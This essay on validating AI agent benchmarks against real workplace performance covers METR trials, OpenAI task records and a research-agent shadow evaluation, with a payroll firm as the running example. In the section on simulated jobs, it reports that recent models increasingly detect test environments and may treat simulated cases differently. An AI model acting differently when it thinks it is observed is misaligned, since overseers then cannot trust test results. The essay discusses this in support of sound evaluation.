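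Two agents can both average 50% on a twelve-task test but differ in how much of their work needs checking. One might pass the same six tasks in every run, so the firm could hand those over immediately. The other might pass all twelve tasks in half of its runs and none in the rest, so someone would have to check everything it did.

The firm should publish both the success rate on each task and the share of test runs in which all five pay runs were correct, because agents with the same average success rate can differ in how often they get all five right. An agent that gets each pay run right 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of test runs if its errors are independent, but in 90% if they always happen together.

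Other results belong beside the score:

- The number of sequences and runs as well as tasks, with the clustered interval. A reader who sees only "240 tasks" will assume too much precision.
- The cost and time per task, including failed attempts. In Liu and Han's tests, the dearest harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model and brought no detectable gain in passes.
- The share of attempts that ended at a spending or time limit, and what happened when the firm doubled it.
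- The score under the firm's second set of duty weights, and with and without resets.
- The number of attempts lost to technical faults. Liu and Han leave these out of the score but count an attempt that reaches a limit like any other. The firm should follow the same rule and have someone check each excluded attempt, since a crash that the agent caused is a failure.

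## Checking the test against real work

The payroll firm now has scores for several agents, but it still has to find out whether a high-scoring agent would do the job well. Employers check tests given to people by comparing scores with later performance at work. The firm can do the same with agents, with the advantage that an agent can work on a copy of the firm's records while the programmer does the real job.

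### How to run the check

The check has four steps:

1. The firm scores several agents on the twelve tasks, including some that it expects to do badly.
2. The programmer handles each new ticket as usual, and every agent attempts the same ticket on a copy of the system.
3. She decides whether she would have accepted each result, without knowing which agent produced it or how that agent scored on the test.
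4. The firm compares the two sets of results.

Including weak agents makes the range of scores wide enough to show a relationship. The programmer doesn't see the scores, so they can't influence her verdicts.

Suppose five agents attempt 40 tickets, which is about five weeks of work. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Test score | Tickets accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 18 of 40 (45%) |
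| B | 55% | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| C | 50% | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| D | 38% | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| E | 20% | 5 of 40 (13%) |

The test predicts the ranking well. Only B and C swap places, and they differ by a single ticket. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 match the test at least this closely, so a test that predicted nothing would have about a 4% chance of doing this well.

It also predicts the size of the differences. The straight line that best fits the table is

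acceptance rate = 0.78 × test score − 3 points

so ten extra points on the test are worth about eight at work, and an agent that scores 60% should get about 44% of its tickets accepted. If the slope were 0.2, the ranking could be just as good, but paying more for the best agent would rarely make sense.

The firm should also compare the kinds of failure on the test with those at work. Suppose misunderstood requests cause a tenth of A's failures on the test but half of its failures at work. The requests in the test are then clearer than real ones. The test may still have ranked the agents correctly because agents that write good code also tend to understand people, but it could misrank a new agent that is good at only one of these.

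Reviewing 200 results at half an hour each takes the programmer 100 hours, or $10,000 at $100 an hour.

### Why few such comparisons exist

Five weeks of tickets may not include a union agreement or the year-end work. A check that covers them takes a year, and by then the suppliers will have replaced all five models.

Few workplaces produce suitable data in the course of normal work either. Employers normally use only one or two of the best agents, which is too few for a useful ranking. People also choose which tasks to hand over, correct the agent halfway and finish the job themselves, so the result reflects both the person's work and the agent's. Testing a person and an agent together is possible but expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that having engineers do 50 one-hour tasks with each new model would cost about $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as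 much with experts.

The companies with the most data also have reasons to keep it private. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on how fast its AI was improving. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

Most published evidence therefore covers only part of the check.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

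The best-known workplace experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested people using AI. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

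Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This surprised many people because AI was doing well on coding benchmarks at the time. The two results are compatible because the developers were incumbents, who could quickly do work that was hard for an AI model without their job context. They also had to check the model's work.

The trial covered a small group of developers and tools from the first half of 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if repeated trials varied as much as medical and economic trials do, their results could range from 55% less time to 193% more. The range is wide mostly because of the assumption about variation, but it is still a good reason not to treat 19% as a constant.

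METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to its February update (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because developers were increasingly reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

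Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30, and every task takes equally long without it. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developers kept the 30 tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving would be 5%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

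The alternatives METR listed have their own drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter, more intense experiments would keep more developers in the study. Assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the comparison would be less precise. Surveys are cheap but hard to trust. In May 2026, METR found that 349 technical workers estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but it saw reasons to doubt the size of that change.

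By November 2026, METR had piloted a fixed task in which each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants could not withhold the task, and none had to work without AI. This design can measure how much more a newer model helps, but not how much AI helps compared with no AI. It also loses the realism of people working on their own projects.

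The payroll firm can avoid the selection problem because its agents attempt every ticket. It should also count unfinished tickets, or an agent could improve its acceptance rate by abandoning the hard ones.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI published its estimates of agents' success on research tasks on 18 November 2026. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

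The kind of work matters as much as the length. The rate is 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for three broader groups from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These rates are the output of AI. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded, and that it sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. The company changed its method for the November figures, so the September description is only a rough guide to how it produced them.

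In September, OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so leaving them out makes the sample look more like a benchmark.

Over the six months to July, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agent's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The September and November success rates may therefore measure different things.

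OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). That change could raise the success rate a lot even if the agents did not improve. If researchers delegate one monitoring task for every four pieces of serving code, the rates above give an overall success rate of 36%. If they switch to three monitoring tasks for every two pieces of serving code, it rises to 57%.

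The mix of tasks could also have shifted the other way. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work, which would tend to hide progress. Rerunning the same 100 old requests with each new model would distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in the mix of tasks.

An agent with a modest success rate can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a 2024 model with help from a mid-career engineer. A researcher who can quickly recognise a bad result loses little time when an agent fails, but the payroll programmer loses more if she has to read the whole overtime code to notice the error.

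### Naam's argument that real horizons are far shorter

The writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

For the benchmark side, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. These horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argues that the gap is growing.

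Part of the 33-fold gap comes from this conversion. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That measured value is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Newer models would presumably do better than Mythos Preview, so the true gap may be between 15-fold and 33-fold.

#### Who sets the human time

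METR mostly times skilled outsiders, while a company may estimate how long its own staff would need. Naam allows for this and mentions a difference of up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

A tenfold correction is reasonable here. METR's four context ratios, from about 6 to 19, came from tasks that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, the same range as Naam's workplace horizons. But four tasks are little evidence, and the correction would be smaller if the OpenAI classifier's estimates reflected an ordinary programmer rather than one of the company's researchers.

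#### The success threshold

Naam compares 80% horizons with 80% horizons, as he should, but his choice of threshold affects how fast agents seem to improve. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough calculation. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, the logistic curves through them give these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
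| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed. It is less certain, because calculating it requires extending each curve far below two hours, but the difference between the two suggests that Naam's evidence of slow growth depends heavily on whether the threshold is 50% or 80%.

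A high threshold is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. The invented agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. If 15% of its requests at work are bound to fail because of a broken tool or an impossible demand, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to ten minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls by four-fifths, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 2.7 hours.

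#### Unclear requests

Benchmark designers try to put everything the agent needs into the instructions. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal may change along the way. An agent that builds the wrong thing without asking has failed at part of the job, so removing every vague request from the record would be too generous to the agent.

People would fail some of the requests too. If colleagues would fail a fifth of them, an agent that does as well as a colleague would score only about 80%, so a fair comparison needs the human success rate on the same requests. The payroll firm could take 20 tickets that an agent failed, have the programmer rewrite them clearly, and give them to the agent again. If it now completes 12, most of the failures were due to the wording. The firm can then decide whether it wants an agent that asks more questions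 or staff who write better tickets.

#### Which tasks people delegate

Researchers may delegate routine work that agents do well, which would make the workplace horizon too long. Or they may do easy ten-minute jobs themselves and delegate the problems they are stuck on, which would make it too short. The direction of the error may also change as agents improve and people trust them with more. Company records alone can't show which way the estimate is off, but a random sample of all the researchers' tasks could.

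Together, these differences could account for the whole gap. A tenfold difference in human time leaves a factor of three or four unexplained, and a modest share of hopeless requests can shorten an 80% horizon by more than that. However, Naam has already corrected OpenAI's figure for such requests, so only errors in that correction could contribute to the gap for OpenAI. Nobody has measured how large each effect is at either company.

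Naam makes a stronger case when he warns employers not to assume that a benchmark horizon will hold in their own workplace, because an employer with vague requests and tools that break will get the lower success rate, whatever the reason for it. His argument that the gap shows benchmarks misjudge the pace of progress is less convincing.

### Two research questions and two rejections

Company records consist mostly of tasks that take hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

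They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt. The other studied how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8, in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each paper, along with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

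The papers' authors nevertheless rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, and one objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after trying a few without success.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers also exceeded the page limit.

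When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures, so neither the model nor the harness alone explains them.

Two papers can't establish how often agents fail at research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. They didn't review papers by people who had the same six days, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the deadline. Conference reviews are noisy too. Experiments at NeurIPS showed that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. But these scores were far from the borderline, and both reviewers were confident in them.

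The study shows that agents can fail at real work in ways a test doesn't reveal. Someone using a benchmark of research engineering would have predicted that the agents could run the experiments, but not that they would abandon the best ideas after a few hours. METR's June 2026 progress report describes a similar pattern inside AI companies, in which agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement. The payroll firm's test left out planning with HR and finance, so the firm should watch that duty most closely in a trial.

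### Simulated jobs and trial deployments

The twelve tasks simulate a job. In a trial deployment, the agent works on the firm's current tickets, either on a copy of the system (a shadow trial) or on the real one (a live trial).

| | Simulated job | Shadow trial | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Old tickets and imitation colleagues | Current tickets, but nobody acts on the results | Current tickets, real colleagues and real consequences |
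| Repeatability | Next year's agents can do the same tasks | The firm can save the tickets and replay them | Each ticket arrives once, and the agent's work changes what comes next |
| Privacy | The firm can disguise the records beforehand | The agent sees current salaries and bank details | It sees these and talks to staff |
| Risk | No effect on pay | No effect on pay if the copy can't reach the bank | Staff may get the wrong pay |

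Agents may also notice that a simulation isn't real. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models increasingly distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because an environment looks fake. If a payroll agent realises that the Jensens are simulated, it may treat them differently from real people. A shadow trial uses real tickets, but the agent can't question staff without disturbing the work the programmer is doing at the same time. Only a live trial fully tests whether the agent asks the right people.

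Privacy limits who can run the trial and who can check its results. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs for one of their two projects because the original paper was still unpublished. The payroll firm would have to withhold far more from a live trial, but it can let an outside programmer inspect the simulated job.

A live trial is also a poor way to learn about rare, serious mistakes. If an agent completes three monthly pay runs without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. A full year without an error only lowers that limit to 22%. The programmer has eleven years of old pay runs. If the agent replays all 132 correctly on a copy, the limit falls to about 2%.

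That calculation assumes the old pay runs are independent and similar to future ones, which isn't quite true because the overtime rules have changed. The firm should therefore start with the replays, then run a shadow trial on current tickets, and only after that let the agent prepare real pay runs. The programmer should keep approving every bank file until the firm has enough live results to decide whether it can do without her check.
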